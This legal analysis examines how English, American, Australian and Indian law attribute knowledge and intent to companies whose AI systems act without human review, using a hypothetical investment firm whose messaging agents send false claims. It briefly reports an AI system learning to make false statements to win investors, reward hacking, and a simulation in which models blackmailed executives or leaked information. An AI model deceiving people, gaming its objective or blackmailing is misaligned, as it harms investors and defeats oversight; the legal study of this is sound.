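# Attributing Intent and Knowledge to Organizations That Use AI Decision Systems

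## How the law gives a company a state of mind, and what AI decisions change

In law, attribution means treating a person's act or state of mind, or some feature of an organization, as the organization's own. Attribution matters for companies because most crimes and some civil wrongs require the prosecutor or claimant to prove a state of mind (in criminal law, mens rea), such as intent or knowledge, as well as a harmful act. A company is a legal person that can own property, make contracts and be prosecuted in its own name, but it has no mind. Courts and legislatures have therefore had to decide whose mind counts as the company's, or what else can stand in for one. This has become harder as companies hand choices to AI decision systems, meaning software that chooses or acts for a company with little or no human review of each choice.

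The problem does not arise for every offence. *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022), an options paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, put convictions of companies and other non-human defendants at over 5,000 in the year to September 2020. That was about 0.6% of all convictions, though the paper treated the data with caution. Many were for strict liability offences, such as breaches of environmental or trading rules, where a defendant can be guilty without knowing or intending all the facts that make up the offence. Lawmakers often wrote those offences with companies in view, but they were typically thinking of human beings when they wrote offences that require a guilty mind.

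### Rules of attribution

The Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand, shows what a rule of attribution does. The chief investment officer and a senior portfolio manager of an investment company used funds it managed to buy a large stake in a listed company. New Zealand law required an investor who knew it held such a stake to give notice of it. The investment company gave none, and its board and managing director did not know about the stake. The court held that the company did know, because for the purposes of that statute, the knowledge of the person who bought the shares with the company's authority counted as the company's own, whatever that person's rank.

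Lord Hoffmann, who gave the judgment, reasoned that there is no company "as such" whose thoughts a court could look for, only rules about whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. Some are in the company's constitution, such as the rule that a board resolution is an act of the company. Others are the ordinary rules of agency, which bind an employer to what its staff do with its authority. Where those rules would defeat the purpose of a statute, the court must work out from the statute's wording and policy whose act or knowledge Parliament meant to count. The answer varies with the statute. A company that authorizes an employee to drive a lorry is not guilty of manslaughter just because he kills someone by driving recklessly. A company may therefore "know" a fact under one law but not under another.

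### Intent, knowledge and the lesser kinds of fault

To illustrate the states of mind that matter here, suppose a used-car dealer has a car for sale that has travelled 90,000 miles, but its odometer shows 40,000.

A person intends a result when she acts in order to bring it about, as when a car dealer winds back an odometer so that buyers will pay more. English courts also let a jury find intent where the defendant saw the result as virtually certain, even if she did not want it. Knowledge is awareness that something is true. The dealer sells the car knowing the displayed mileage is false if she has read the service record, which gives the real figure. Wilful blindness is suspecting a fact and choosing not to find out. The dealer is wilfully blind if she doubts the odometer but leaves the service record in its envelope to avoid knowing. The law often treats her as if she knew.

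Recklessness is being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. The dealer is reckless if she realizes that cars from a certain auction sometimes have altered displays, but advertises the figure without the five-minute check that would show whether it was right. Negligence doesn't require awareness of the risk. For example, it may never occur to the dealer that the display might be wrong, though a careful dealer would have checked. The Law Commission describes criminal negligence as a failure to meet a required standard, with no mental element. The civil wrong of negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it and harm that the breach caused.

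Wilful blindness can satisfy an offence's knowledge requirement, but recklessness cannot unless the offence allows for it. A reckless person saw the risk, while a negligent person should have seen it but did not. If a dealer works alone, these are all questions about what one person thought, but if a dealership has 300 staff and an automated pricing system, a court must first decide whose thoughts to examine.

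### Direct and vicarious liability

A company's liability is direct when the wrong is its own and vicarious when the wrong is somebody else's. If a bakery's driver, while making deliveries, carelessly hits a cyclist, the bakery is vicariously liable for his negligence even though its managers did nothing wrong. If the directors sent the van out knowing that its brakes had failed inspection, the bakery is directly liable.

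English criminal law rarely uses vicarious liability outside strict liability offences. For offences that require a state of mind, the common law attributes to a company the state of mind of a person with enough status and authority to be its "directing mind and will". A 2023 Act extended attribution to senior managers for certain economic crimes. Courts in many parts of the United States also attribute the crimes of ordinary employees to the company.

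Both kinds of liability usually depend on a human having done something wrong. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, a study of corporate liability for AI harms, Petrin (2026) concludes that in countries such as the United Kingdom and Canada, a company is therefore not liable unless someone can establish a human wrong, except under strict liability. The software cannot take the employee's place under existing law, because only humans and legal entities can be agents for the purposes of vicarious liability. Petrin finds more scope for holding companies liable in the United States, where some courts have combined the acts or states of mind of several people and attributed them to the company.

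### The Law Commission's example

The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (July 2025) considers what happens when no human is at fault in the way the law requires, but makes no proposals for reform. It starts from two features of modern AI: autonomy, the ability to pursue objectives with little or no human input, and adaptiveness, the ability to learn and so to change its outputs over time. AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them, and unless a person or company is held responsible for what they do, no one will be.

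The paper's example is a company that uses an autonomous, adaptive AI system for all its communications with investors and potential investors. The system learns that making false statements about the company's investment products is more likely to win agreements, and it begins to make them. No human checks the messages before they go out, and no employee knows they contain falsehoods.

The relevant crime, under section 89 of the *Financial Services Act 2012*, has two mental elements. First, the defendant must make a statement that is false or misleading in a material respect, either knowing that it is or being reckless as to whether it is. Dishonestly concealing material facts also satisfies this element. Second, the defendant must intend to induce another person to enter into, or refrain from entering into, a relevant agreement (broadly, one for a regulated investment activity), or be reckless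 as to whether the statement or concealment may do so. The section also covers inducing people to exercise, or not to exercise, rights that an investment gives them. There must be a link to the United Kingdom, for example that the statement came from there or that the person it was meant to influence was there. An individual convicted in the Crown Court faces up to 10 years in prison, but a company can only be fined.

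The messages are meant to win agreements, so most of the difficulty lies in the first element. To prove knowledge, the prosecution would have to show that the company actually knew a false statement had been made. The company knew its system was making statements, but it did not know of any particular one, because nobody read them.

Recklessness looks more promising, but the Law Commission sees two obstacles. Under the test the House of Lords set in *R v G* (2003), the company must have been aware of a risk that the system would send false statements. Because the system adapts, the company may not have foreseen that particular risk. Taking the risk must also have been unreasonable in the circumstances, and it may not have been if the company thought falsehoods highly unlikely, perhaps after careful development and testing.

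Publicity about the risks of AI makes the first obstacle easier to overcome. The same paper describes AI systems that invent plausible falsehoods, and "reward hacking", in which a system pursues its objective in ways its developers did not intend. It also describes a test by the AI developer Anthropic that placed 16 advanced models in a simulated business. Some of them blackmailed fictional executives or leaked information to competitors, even when told not to. A company that uses such a system to win investors will struggle to persuade a court that nobody there thought it might make false statements. But this publicity is only evidence of awareness. The prosecution must still show that someone whose state of mind counts as the company's was aware of the risk, and whether it was reasonable to take that risk is a separate question.

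The example also assumes, as the Law Commission states, that the company "made" the statements its system sent. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* reports on a legal statement about the private law of AI harms by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology. The Taskforce found that no English case settles whether an AI-generated statement can count as one made for a person or company. On its analysis, a business may be liable if it presents a chatbot to the public as communicating for it. The civil wrong of deceit raises the same problem as section 89, because a chatbot's false statement can amount to deceit only if the developer or user intended the false output or was reckless about its truth.

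### When a liability gap is a defect

A liability gap is a harm for which no natural or legal person is liable. An acquittal under section 89 would not by itself prove that there is a gap, because the investors might still recover their losses through a civil claim, such as one for negligent misstatement. The gap would be complete only if every prosecution and civil claim against every possible defendant failed.

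Even a complete gap in liability need not be a fault in the law. The Law Commission points out that people are not always liable in civil law for the harm they cause, and that only certain conduct is criminal. It gives the example of a domestic cleaning robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. The harm may well count as foreseeable, because negligence law covers even very small risks and, as the paper puts it, "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected". But if the maker took all reasonable precautions, it breached no duty, and the family may have no claim in negligence. The same would be true of an accident with a carefully made machine without AI. The law may impose liability to compensate a victim or to punish an offender, and the Law Commission judges whether a gap is unsatisfactory in light of those different purposes.

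Commentators tend to think such gaps are uncommon. Petrin calls them "possible but likely rare", because someone can usually trace an AI harm to a company's failure in design, testing, deployment or supervision. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce expects existing contract and tort law to govern most cases. But the Taskforce's subject is private law, where carelessness is often enough for liability. Offences that require knowledge or intent are harder, and Petrin lists them as one of two narrow areas where real gaps may remain. The other is unforeseeable harm despite reasonable care. The Law Commission cites an opposing view from the academic lawyer Mark Dsouza, who thinks criminal law already has the resources to cope, at least in the medium term. The Commission itself does not appear to be planning early reform. The new projects in its *14th programme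 of Law Reform* (2025) include product liability for emerging technologies and automated decisions in the public sector, but not corporate crime committed through AI.

### The investor-messages case

In the Commission's example, the humans know almost nothing. In real organizations, people and records usually hold parts of the truth. The investor-messages case, which is hypothetical, adds this partial knowledge.

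An investment company uses three AI systems to win new investors. A planning agent chooses which messages to send, a drafting agent writes them, and a checking model examines a sample for false claims. A clerk then approves the messages in batches without reading them. As in the Commission's example, false claims win more agreements, and the messages have come to contain them. The company holds four pieces of information, each in a different place.

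| Where the information is | What it is |
|---|---|
| Sales director | The sign-up target, and the fact that messages go out unread |
| Engineer | The planning agent's score depends on sign-ups alone |
| Complaints clerk | Complaints of false claims have risen from 5 to 40 a month |
| Checking model's log, which nobody has opened | False claims in 12 of 100 sampled messages |

Nobody knows that any particular message is false, and nobody told the software to lie. Sales directors ordinarily have sign-up targets. The complaints clerk has seen allegations, which may or may not be right. Only the log identifies specific false messages, and it has gone unopened, like the car dealer's service record in its envelope. But the dealer left the record unopened because she suspected what was in it. The facts don't show that anyone had such a suspicion about the log, and without one, failing to open it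 is not wilful blindness.

A single person who held all four pieces of information could hardly deny having seen a risk of false statements. Whether the company saw it depends on the rule of attribution. Identification attributes to the company the state of mind of a director or senior manager, while respondeat superior attributes that of any employee acting in the course of the job. Aggregation combines facts known to different people. Corporate culture and systems intentionality instead base the company's state of mind on its practices and the way it has arranged its work, including its decision to reward sign-ups and to send the messages without anyone reading them first.

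## Identification: using the mind of a director or senior manager

Under the identification doctrine, a court looks for the company's "directing mind and will". English judges took the phrase from a shipping case and applied it in criminal law, where it covered little more than the board. Parliament extended the rule to senior managers for economic crimes in 2023 and for all offences in 2026. Under every version of the rule, the prosecutor must find a human being whose guilt the court can treat as the company's.

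### A shipowner and a supermarket

*Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum* (1915) was a civil claim for a cargo of benzine lost in a fire after the ship, which had defective boilers, ran aground. By statute, a shipowner was not liable for a fire loss that happened without his "actual fault or privity", meaning his own fault or knowledge rather than his crew's. The owner was a company, so the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, had to identify a person whose fault would count as the company's own. It chose Mr Lennard, the director who managed the ship. Viscount Haldane reasoned that a company has no mind or body, so a court must look for its will in somebody who is "the very ego and centre of the personality of the corporation". The company had to prove that Lennard was not at fault, but he gave no evidence and it lost.

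The doctrine's leading criminal case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971). Tesco advertised washing powder at a reduced price. One of its shops ran out of the reduced packs, an assistant put out full-price ones, and the shop's manager failed to notice. A customer paid a shilling more than the advertised price. The prosecution did not have to prove intent, but Tesco had a defence if the fault lay with "another person" and the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions. The court had to decide whether the shop manager was "another person" or counted as Tesco itself.

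The House of Lords held that the shop manager was "another person", separate from the company, and Tesco was not guilty. Lord Reid distinguished somebody who acts for a company from somebody who acts as the company. The board and the managing director act as the company, and other senior officers may do so if the board has delegated some of its powers to them. The manager ran one shop among hundreds and took orders from people above him, so he acted only for the company. Viscount Dilhorne asked whether a person actually controlled all or part of the company's operations without taking orders from anyone else in it. Lord Morris justified the narrow test on the moral ground that criminal courts do not generally punish people for the misdeeds of others.

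### Whose knowledge the rule was meant to count

In *Meridian* (1995), a company had failed to disclose a shareholding, and its chief investment officer's knowledge counted as the company's although the board knew nothing. Lord Hoffmann reconciled this with the earlier cases by treating each as a decision about a particular statute. In *Lennard's*, the court had looked for the person who did the job an individual shipowner would have done. In *Tesco*, Parliament had given careful employers a defence, which would have been worth little if every shop manager's mistake counted as the company's own.

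Lord Hoffmann contrasted *Tesco* with a case about suppliers of ready-mixed concrete, who had promised a court not to make price-fixing agreements. Local managers made such agreements anyway, against their superiors' orders. The House of Lords held the companies in contempt, because such a promise would mean little if a company could avoid liability by telling its staff to comply.

On this approach, a court can look beyond the company's "directing mind and will" and count the mind of someone quite junior if the statute would otherwise fail. English criminal courts have rarely done so. In *R v St Regis Paper Co* (2011), a technical manager had deliberately falsified a paper mill's pollution records. The Court of Appeal saw nothing in the regulations to justify departing from *Tesco* and quashed the company's conviction.

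### Barclays

*SFO v Barclays* (2018) showed how narrow the doctrine could be even at the top of a company. During the 2008 financial crisis, Barclays raised capital from Qatari investors. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud, alleged that the bank had agreed to pay them extra fees and disguised these as payments for advisory services. The SFO relied on the alleged dishonesty of senior executives, including the chief executive and the finance director. The Crown Court dismissed the charges against the bank, and the SFO asked the High Court to revive them.

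Lord Justice Davis refused. He looked at the executives' authority over this particular transaction, whatever their rank. They did not have "entire authority" to do the deal, because the board and its committees had kept the final decision for themselves. On the prosecution's own case, the board did not know what the arrangements really were. He held that one director's knowledge is not necessarily and for all purposes the board's knowledge. Courts later acquitted every executive who stood trial.

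*Corporate Prosecutions*, the joint guidance of the SFO and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales, draws a demanding test from the case. The individual must have had full discretion to act independently of the board in the function concerned. Prosecutors must therefore study the company's constitution, governance and delegations of authority to determine whose mind to examine.

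### Small firms and large ones

Suppose the owner of a three-person investment firm reads a false claim in a draft message and sends it. She is the firm's directing mind, so both she and the firm are guilty. At a company with 5,000 staff, the head of investor relations reads the same claim and sends it. He reports to an executive who reports to the board, and neither the executive nor the board hears about it. Under *Tesco* the large company has committed no offence, although it sent the same false claim and may have made far more money from it.

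The Law Commission made this objection in its 2022 options paper, and added that *Barclays* had shown that the doctrine was unpredictable and encouraged poor governance. A board that delegates much and asks few questions is less likely to know anything a prosecutor could use. The companies that benefit are few but economically important. In 2022, only about 8,000 of the United Kingdom's 5.5 million businesses had 250 or more employees, but they provided 39% of jobs and nearly half of turnover (Horder, 2025, *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*).

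One argument for the old rule is that directors have nobody above them in the company, so they betray no higher authority there when they commit a crime on its behalf. A manager who bribes a customer the week after the board has banned bribery does betray the board, and Horder thinks it unfair to label the company a briber in that situation. But he accepts that *Barclays* weakens the argument, since a single director can also deceive the rest of the board. The argument also doesn't help much when the board is ignorant because it chose to hear little, since the company's innocence then depends on an arrangement it made for itself.

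### The senior manager test

Parliament first responded with section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which applied to a list of economic crimes, including fraud, bribery and money laundering, committed on or after 26 December 2023. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced it on 29 June 2026. As Wallace's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets out, the new section covers every offence in the law of any part of the United Kingdom. If a senior manager commits one while acting within "the actual or apparent scope of their authority", "the organisation also commits the offence". The section applies to partnerships as well as companies.

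Both Acts define a senior manager as "an individual who plays a significant role" either in making decisions about how "the whole or a substantial part" of the organization's activities are to be managed or organized, or in actually managing or organizing them. According to Leo Seelig and Katie Bacon, barristers at Red Lion Chambers, the Act's explanatory notes emphasize substance over form. Board membership, job title, salary and employee status are not decisive. The notes give strategic compliance roles and significant roles in human resources as examples.

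It is uncertain how large a "substantial part" must be. The Law Commission thought that the manager of one store would not usually qualify, but that if a company published two newspapers, the senior management of each would. Horder asks what happens if the company owns a string of local papers, each with an editor who does the same job. He also doubts that a company should be identified with someone who runs its IT and mostly follows rules that others set. That doubt matters for AI because the person who runs IT may have more practical control over an automated system than any director.

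The manager's authority can be actual or apparent. Actual authority is what the company has given the manager. SMB's *Taxi for "directing mind and will"! A suitable vehicle has arrived* (2026) explains that apparent authority is what an outsider would reasonably believe the manager has. Nobody has to have authorized the crime itself, according to the explanatory notes cited by Travers Smith. Weightmans reports similar notes to section 196, under which it was enough that the manager was authorized to do that type of act. A finance director who is allowed to publish accounts is therefore acting within her authority when she publishes false ones.

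This would probably change the result in *Barclays*. The chief executive of a bank is plainly a senior manager, and the prosecution need no longer show that he could close the deal alone. SMB notes, however, that Barclays had set out its delegated authority clearly and told the other side about it, which leaves room to argue about the executives' apparent authority. The Law Commission had suggested dropping the authority requirement, so that it would be enough for the senior manager to have engaged in, authorized or permitted the conduct.

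Good compliance procedures do not give a company a defence. The prosecution also does not have to prove that the manager meant to benefit the company. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives the example of a senior manager who fraudulently moves the company's money into his own account, which could in theory make the company guilty of a fraud on itself. Where all the conduct took place abroad, the organization is liable only if it would have committed the offence by doing the same thing there itself.

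Without a compliance defence, much depends on whether the prosecutor chooses to charge. An early July 2026 version of the joint CPS and SFO guidance still described section 196 rather than section 250, but its public interest factors give some idea of how prosecutors will decide. An ineffective compliance programme counts in favour of prosecution, while a genuinely effective one counts against it, as does evidence that the offence was the isolated act of a rogue director.

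There has been little enforcement so far. Slaughter and May reported in May 2026 that prosecutors had brought no proceedings under section 196 in the two and a half years since it came into force. Two weeks after section 250 took effect, participants in a Red Lion Chambers discussion, which included a speaker from the SFO, did not expect a significant wave of new cases.

### Both tests on the investor-messages case

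Suppose prosecutors charge the investment company under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 with making false statements to investors.

At common law, the prosecution must first identify who had full discretion over messages to investors. The board collectively had it, and the sales director had it only if the board had fully delegated that function to her. If she needed approval for the campaign or its budget, *Barclays* suggests that she was not the directing mind for this purpose, even if she sat on the board.

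Identification also depends on what that person knew. The facts do not show that the board had any of the four pieces of information. The sales director knew the sign-up target and that messages went out unread, but she did not know that any message was false. The engineer and the complaints clerk are too junior for their knowledge to count as the company's, unless a court followed *Meridian* and held that Parliament meant it to count under section 89. Even then, the clerk knew only of allegations and the engineer only of a scoring rule, so neither would have known that a statement was false.

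The senior manager test makes the first step easier. Winning investors is surely a substantial part of an investment company's activities, and the sales director organizes it, so she is very likely a senior manager. Sending promotional messages is the type of thing she has authority to do.

| Person | Directing mind for these messages? | Senior manager? | What the person knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Yes, acting together | Executive members, very likely | None of the four facts, so far as anyone can show |
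| Sales director | Only with full discretion | Very likely | The target, and that messages went out unread |
| Engineer | No | Probably not, unless he runs the company's AI systems as a whole | The planning agent's score depended on sign-ups alone |
| Complaints clerk | No | No | Complaints had risen from 5 to 40 a month |

But section 250 attributes a senior manager's crime to the company, so it applies only if the manager "commits an offence". The sales director intended the messages to win investors, which satisfies one part of section 89, but she did not know they were false. On these facts, the prosecution must prove that she was reckless.

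The reform would make a difference if the facts changed slightly. Suppose the sales director had opened the checking model's log, seen that 12 of 100 sampled messages contained false claims, and left the system running because sign-ups were good. She would have known that false messages were going out, and could hardly deny being reckless about the next batch. The company might still escape liability at common law, because she answered to the board, but it would very probably be guilty under the senior manager test.

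Suppose the head of compliance learned of the falsehoods from the log but told nobody and sent no messages, while the sales director kept sending messages without knowing about the falsehoods. Both may be senior managers, but section 250 has no provision for joining one manager's knowledge to another's conduct. It lets the prosecution consider many more people, but one of them must still have committed the whole offence.

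### Was the manager who deployed the system reckless?

A prosecutor could reply that the manager who put the system into use is such a person. If the sales director chose to let software write to investors with nobody reading the messages, that choice may itself have been reckless, and the prosecutor would then need no theory of corporate or artificial minds.

The reply works in many realistic cases. To be reckless under *R v G*, the sales director need not have foreseen which message would be false, or why. Someone who posts 100 letters suspecting that a few contain falsehoods is reckless about each of them. If the director had read about chatbots inventing facts, she would have trouble denying that she suspected this system of doing the same.

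If she asked for the checking model, she foresaw the risk of false claims, because companies do not usually install software to look for them unless somebody thinks there may be some. She could answer that installing a checker was a sensible precaution, and at first it may have been. But a checker is of little use if nobody opens its log. If she knew that nobody did, the prosecution could fairly say that she saw the danger and did nothing about it. If the engineer added the checker without telling her, it proves only what the engineer foresaw, and he is probably not a senior manager.

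The timing of the sales director's knowledge also matters. The system may have been accurate in every test before it was deployed, so her decision to deploy it in January could have been reasonable even though its messages were full of falsehoods by June. The prosecution would then rely on her decision to keep it running, and would need to show what she had learned since January. The rise in complaints would be strong evidence if she had known about it, but only the clerk did.

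Section 250 creates a further difficulty that the common law test does not raise in the same way. It requires the sales director to have committed the offence, and section 89 applies to a person who makes a statement. So even if the company made the statements its system sent, she must have made them too. The prosecution would argue that a person who sets a machine to send messages sends them herself, as with an automatic mailing. The director's lawyers would answer that she did not write, choose or see these messages. The Law Commission's alternative wording might have worked better here, because a manager who leaves a system running has at least permitted what it does.

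Some offences also require more than recklessness. Fraud by false representation under the Fraud Act 2006 requires a dishonest representation by somebody who knows that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading. The sales director might well know that a message could be wrong, but failing to check it is not in itself dishonest.

The reply therefore works only where a senior manager saw the danger and carried on. Carelessness, however serious, is not enough if she did not think about the danger. This revives part of the old complaint about governance, because a conscientious manager who commissions a risk assessment creates evidence that she foresaw the risk, while one who never asks leaves less evidence. A jury can disbelieve a manager who says she never thought about the risk, and can infer from the circumstances that she was aware of it. If it believes her, it must acquit both her and the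 company.

### Directors who read only the summary

AI can also reduce what directors know. The papers for a board meeting may run to hundreds of pages, and a director can now ask a chatbot for a two-page summary. Australia's Federal Court commented on this practice in *ASIC v Bekier* (March 2026). The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, brought the civil case against former directors and officers of the casino company Star Entertainment over Star's dealings with Suncity, a business that brought gamblers to Star's casinos and reportedly had criminal links.

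The directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to review hundreds of pages before each meeting, particularly when critical papers arrived minutes before it began. Justice Michael Lee was critical of that argument, according to Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance*. The firm concludes from the case that AI cannot replace a director's own informed judgment, because the statutory duty of care and diligence is personal and a director cannot delegate it. AAP's *Warning to boards as ex-Star boss raked over the coals* quotes the judge: "The use of technology may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment." ASIC had sued in December 2022 over earlier events, before chatbots were common in offices, so the remark is best read as guidance to boards, not a ruling on a director who had relied on a chatbot.

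Hanrahan (2026), in *ASIC and The Star*, reports that the former chief executive, Matt Bekier, breached his duty in four of the seven instances that ASIC alleged. ASIC proved all three of its claims against Paula Martin, the former general counsel. The non-executive directors did not breach their duties. In June the court fined Bekier A$700,000 and disqualified him from managing companies for six years, and it fined Martin A$400,000 and disqualified her for seven (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026, *ASIC v Bekier*). According to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*, the court found that Martin had known of alarming information about a gambling junket and failed to report it to the board.

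A director can breach the duty of care in *Bekier* by not knowing something, but attribution of knowledge depends on what she actually knew. Suppose the investment company's board pack has the checking model's log in an appendix, and every director reads only an AI summary that leaves the log out. The directors received the log but are unaware of its contents, so they do not know that the messages are false. A court might well infer that a director had read papers she was sent, but a record showing that she opened only the summary would rebut the inference.

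If the summary mentions the false claims, she knows of them, even though she learned of them from software. If she suspects that the appendix contains bad news and uses the summary to avoid seeing it, she is wilfully blind. Most likely, she knows that summaries sometimes omit important things but relies on one anyway because she is busy. She is then aware of a risk that she has missed something, but not yet of a risk that the company is lying to investors, which is what section 89 requires. An Australian court might find that she had failed in her duty of care, but an English prosecutor would still need to find someone with a guilty mind.

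### Could software be the directing mind?

If software reads the papers and makes the decisions, a court might ask whether the software is now the directing mind. The cases give this idea some support. Under *Barclays*, a directing mind must have full discretion over a function, independent of the board. The planning agent decides which messages thousands of investors receive, and nobody reviews its choices, so in that narrow respect it fits the description better than the bank's chief executive did. *Meridian* might seem to help as well, since it lets a court treat whatever mind is needed to make a statute work as the company's.

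The legal texts count against treating an AI system as a senior manager or as the company's directing mind. Section 250 defines a senior manager as "an individual", which in ordinary legal usage means a human being. At common law, the Court of Appeal's test in *R v Andrews-Weatherfoil* (1972) is whether a "natural person" has the status and authority to be treated as the company itself, and the CPS guidance repeats this test.

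The Supreme Court of India reached the same position in September 2026, after a long review of the English cases. In *Sanofi India Ltd vs Central Bureau Of Investigation* (2026), investigators had charged a drug company with conspiring with a public official to sell medicines at inflated prices, but had charged none of its staff. The company asked the courts to end the case for that reason. The judges refused, as The Pioneer's *Company can face criminal prosecution even if no individual named as accused* (2026) reports, but held that a company can have a guilty mind only through attribution from natural persons. The court's test for identifying those persons is flexible. According to LiveLaw's *Companies Can Be Prosecuted Even Without Naming Individual Officers*, the court looks first at the company's own authority, then at delegated authority, and then at the purpose of the statute. Bar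 and Bench's *Company can face criminal trial even if guilty employee is not identified* adds that the court was not looking for one permanent directing mind. A prosecutor in India may therefore start a case before knowing which employee was guilty. That would not help with the investor messages, where there may be no guilty employee.

Changing the wording would not be enough, because a directing mind must have the state of mind that the offence requires. The planning agent selected messages that won sign-ups, and its score did not depend on whether they were true. Whether it "knew" anything is disputed. The checking model detected false claims but sent no messages. Even if a court treated each program as a person, it would find the conduct in one and the closest thing to knowledge in another, which is the same problem it has with the staff.

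On Horder's account, identification justifies punishing a company because its directors are moral agents who can fairly be blamed. The company shares that blame because their acts are its acts. If the planning agent is not a moral agent, identifying the company with it leaves no blame to share. A legislature could still hold a company responsible for its software as if the software were a manager, but it would need a different justification, and in the United Kingdom it would have to amend section 250.

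## Counting employees, and perhaps software, as the company's agents

American federal courts apply respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), under which a company is liable for wrongs that its employees and agents commit in the course of their work. The wrongdoer's rank does not matter, so courts do not have to find the company's directing mind. The rule comes from civil law, where it makes a bakery pay for its driver's carelessness, and in 1909 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to use it in criminal law. Because the rule already covers the most junior employee, several scholars have asked whether it could also cover software that does an employee's job.

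### The American rule

In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co v United States* (1909), a railway's traffic managers paid rebates to sugar shippers, which brought their cost below the published rates. A federal statute banned such rebates and treated the acts of a railway's agents, within the scope of their employment, as the railway's own. The railway argued that this was unconstitutional because a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The managers had used the authority the company gave them to set rates, and the Court saw no good reason why the law could not attribute their knowledge and purposes, as well as their acts, to the company. It added that companies carried on most of the country's commerce, so immunity would leave the government with little means of controlling them.

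Federal courts now apply the rule to crimes generally. The prosecution must prove that an employee or agent committed the offence with whatever state of mind it requires, acted within the scope of his employment, and meant at least partly to benefit the company. The company need not have gained anything, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency*, an article on tracing fault through AI systems. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, defines the scope of employment broadly, to include work the employer assigned and any "course of conduct subject to the employer's control".

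Some states are stricter about whose crimes they attribute to a company. The Model Penal Code, a template that many of them drew on, generally requires the board or a "high managerial agent" to have authorized, committed or recklessly tolerated the offence. This is closer to the English rule.

### Too broad and too narrow

Critics object that the federal rule lets courts convict companies that did nothing wrong. In *United States v Hilton Hotels Corp* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, took part in an illegal boycott by threatening to stop buying from a supplier that had not paid its contribution to a local association for attracting conventions. The hotel's manager had told him not to take part, but the appeal court upheld the company's conviction because the agent had acted within the scope of his job. A company that forbids a crime can therefore be as guilty as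 one that encourages it, and the difference matters only when prosecutors decide whom to charge and judges decide the sentence.

The rule can also let a badly run company escape criminal liability, because it applies only when an employee has committed a crime that can be attributed to the company. If a company sets reckless targets and ignores warnings, but no single employee has the guilty mind the offence requires, the rule does not make the company liable.

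Automation makes this more likely, and it can also shift blame onto the person nearest the system. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Mukherjee and Chang take the case to show that liability can fall on the closest human regardless of how much control that person had over the system. But federal investigators found that the driver's distraction was the probable cause of the crash.

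If the American rule governed the investor-messages case, the engineer and the complaints clerk would no longer be too junior to count. But the clerk who approves the messages in batches doesn't know what is in them, and the complaints clerk has some reason to suspect but doesn't send any. Respondeat superior, like the senior manager test, requires one person to have committed the whole offence.

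### Software as an employee

In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) proposes treating some software as an employee for the purposes of liability. Employers are ordinarily liable for injuries their workers cause, but the rules date from a time when only humans could act for a company, so they apply awkwardly, if at all, to software. Meanwhile, software is replacing staff, and he writes that some companies have noticed the loophole and are automating quickly to limit their liability. He concludes that the law should define employment by function, so that an algorithm is "employed" if a company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. If the algorithm causes criminal or civil harm, the company should be liable "just as if the algorithm were a human employee".

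Control and benefit both matter. A shop benefits when a search engine sends it customers, but it does not control the search engine and should not answer for its errors. A bank that trains a lending model, sets its approval threshold and earns the interest meets both conditions. Cases between these two will be harder. An airline that rents a pricing tool, for example, takes most of the benefit, but the vendor may have most of the control because it can change the tool overnight.

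The proposal is appealing. If a bank would be liable for a loan officer who turned applicants away because of their race, it seems that the bank should also be liable if it replaces him with a model that does the same.

Respondeat superior attributes both an employee's act and the employee's state of mind to the company. If software has no state of mind, counting it as an employee attributes only the act. That may be enough for a wrong that requires no intent or knowledge, but not for fraud.

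The words "just as if" have two possible readings. On a narrow reading, the court treats the software's conduct as an employee's conduct and must find the state of mind somewhere else. On a wider reading, the court imagines a human who did the same thing with the same information, and asks what that person must have known or intended. The wider reading would supply the missing state of mind, but the company would then be guilty because of an imaginary person's thoughts. In a separate argument about knowledge, Diamantis claims that a company's mind can extend into its software. That argument does not depend on treating the software as an employee.

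Petrin doubts that the law should treat software as a company's agent. The *Restatement* regards a computer program as an instrument through which a person acts, not as an agent. Mukherjee and Chang add that legal agency is a relationship of trust to which both sides consent, and software cannot consent. Courts or legislatures could extend the category to software by analogy, but Petrin sees no sign that they want to. Even if they extended it, a claimant would have to show that the software had satisfied every element of the wrong and had acted within the scope of its tasks. He thinks the case for AI agency depends on real gaps in liability, and he expects few.

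The instrument view also makes the employee analogy less necessary, because a tool's output is already its user's own act. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information its website's chatbot gave a customer, without needing to call the chatbot an agent. But a tool has no state of mind, so an offence that requires one still depends on what the user knew. Petrin accepts that the view is harder to sustain when a system's actions change over time and are hard to foresee.

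### Intent as a legal tool

Another way to deal with the missing state of mind is to deny that the law needs a real one. *The Phantom Agent*, a May 2026 article by Gervais and Nay, argues that legal intent has always been a device for deciding when legal consequences follow, not a description of what someone was thinking. Courts infer it from conduct or impute it when there is good reason to.

Gervais and Nay's clearest support comes from contract law. In *Lucy v Zehmer* (1954), a farmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. American statutes allow "electronic agents" to form contracts that no human reviews. Gervais and Nay argue that the company supplies the necessary intent when it decides to use the system for transactions.

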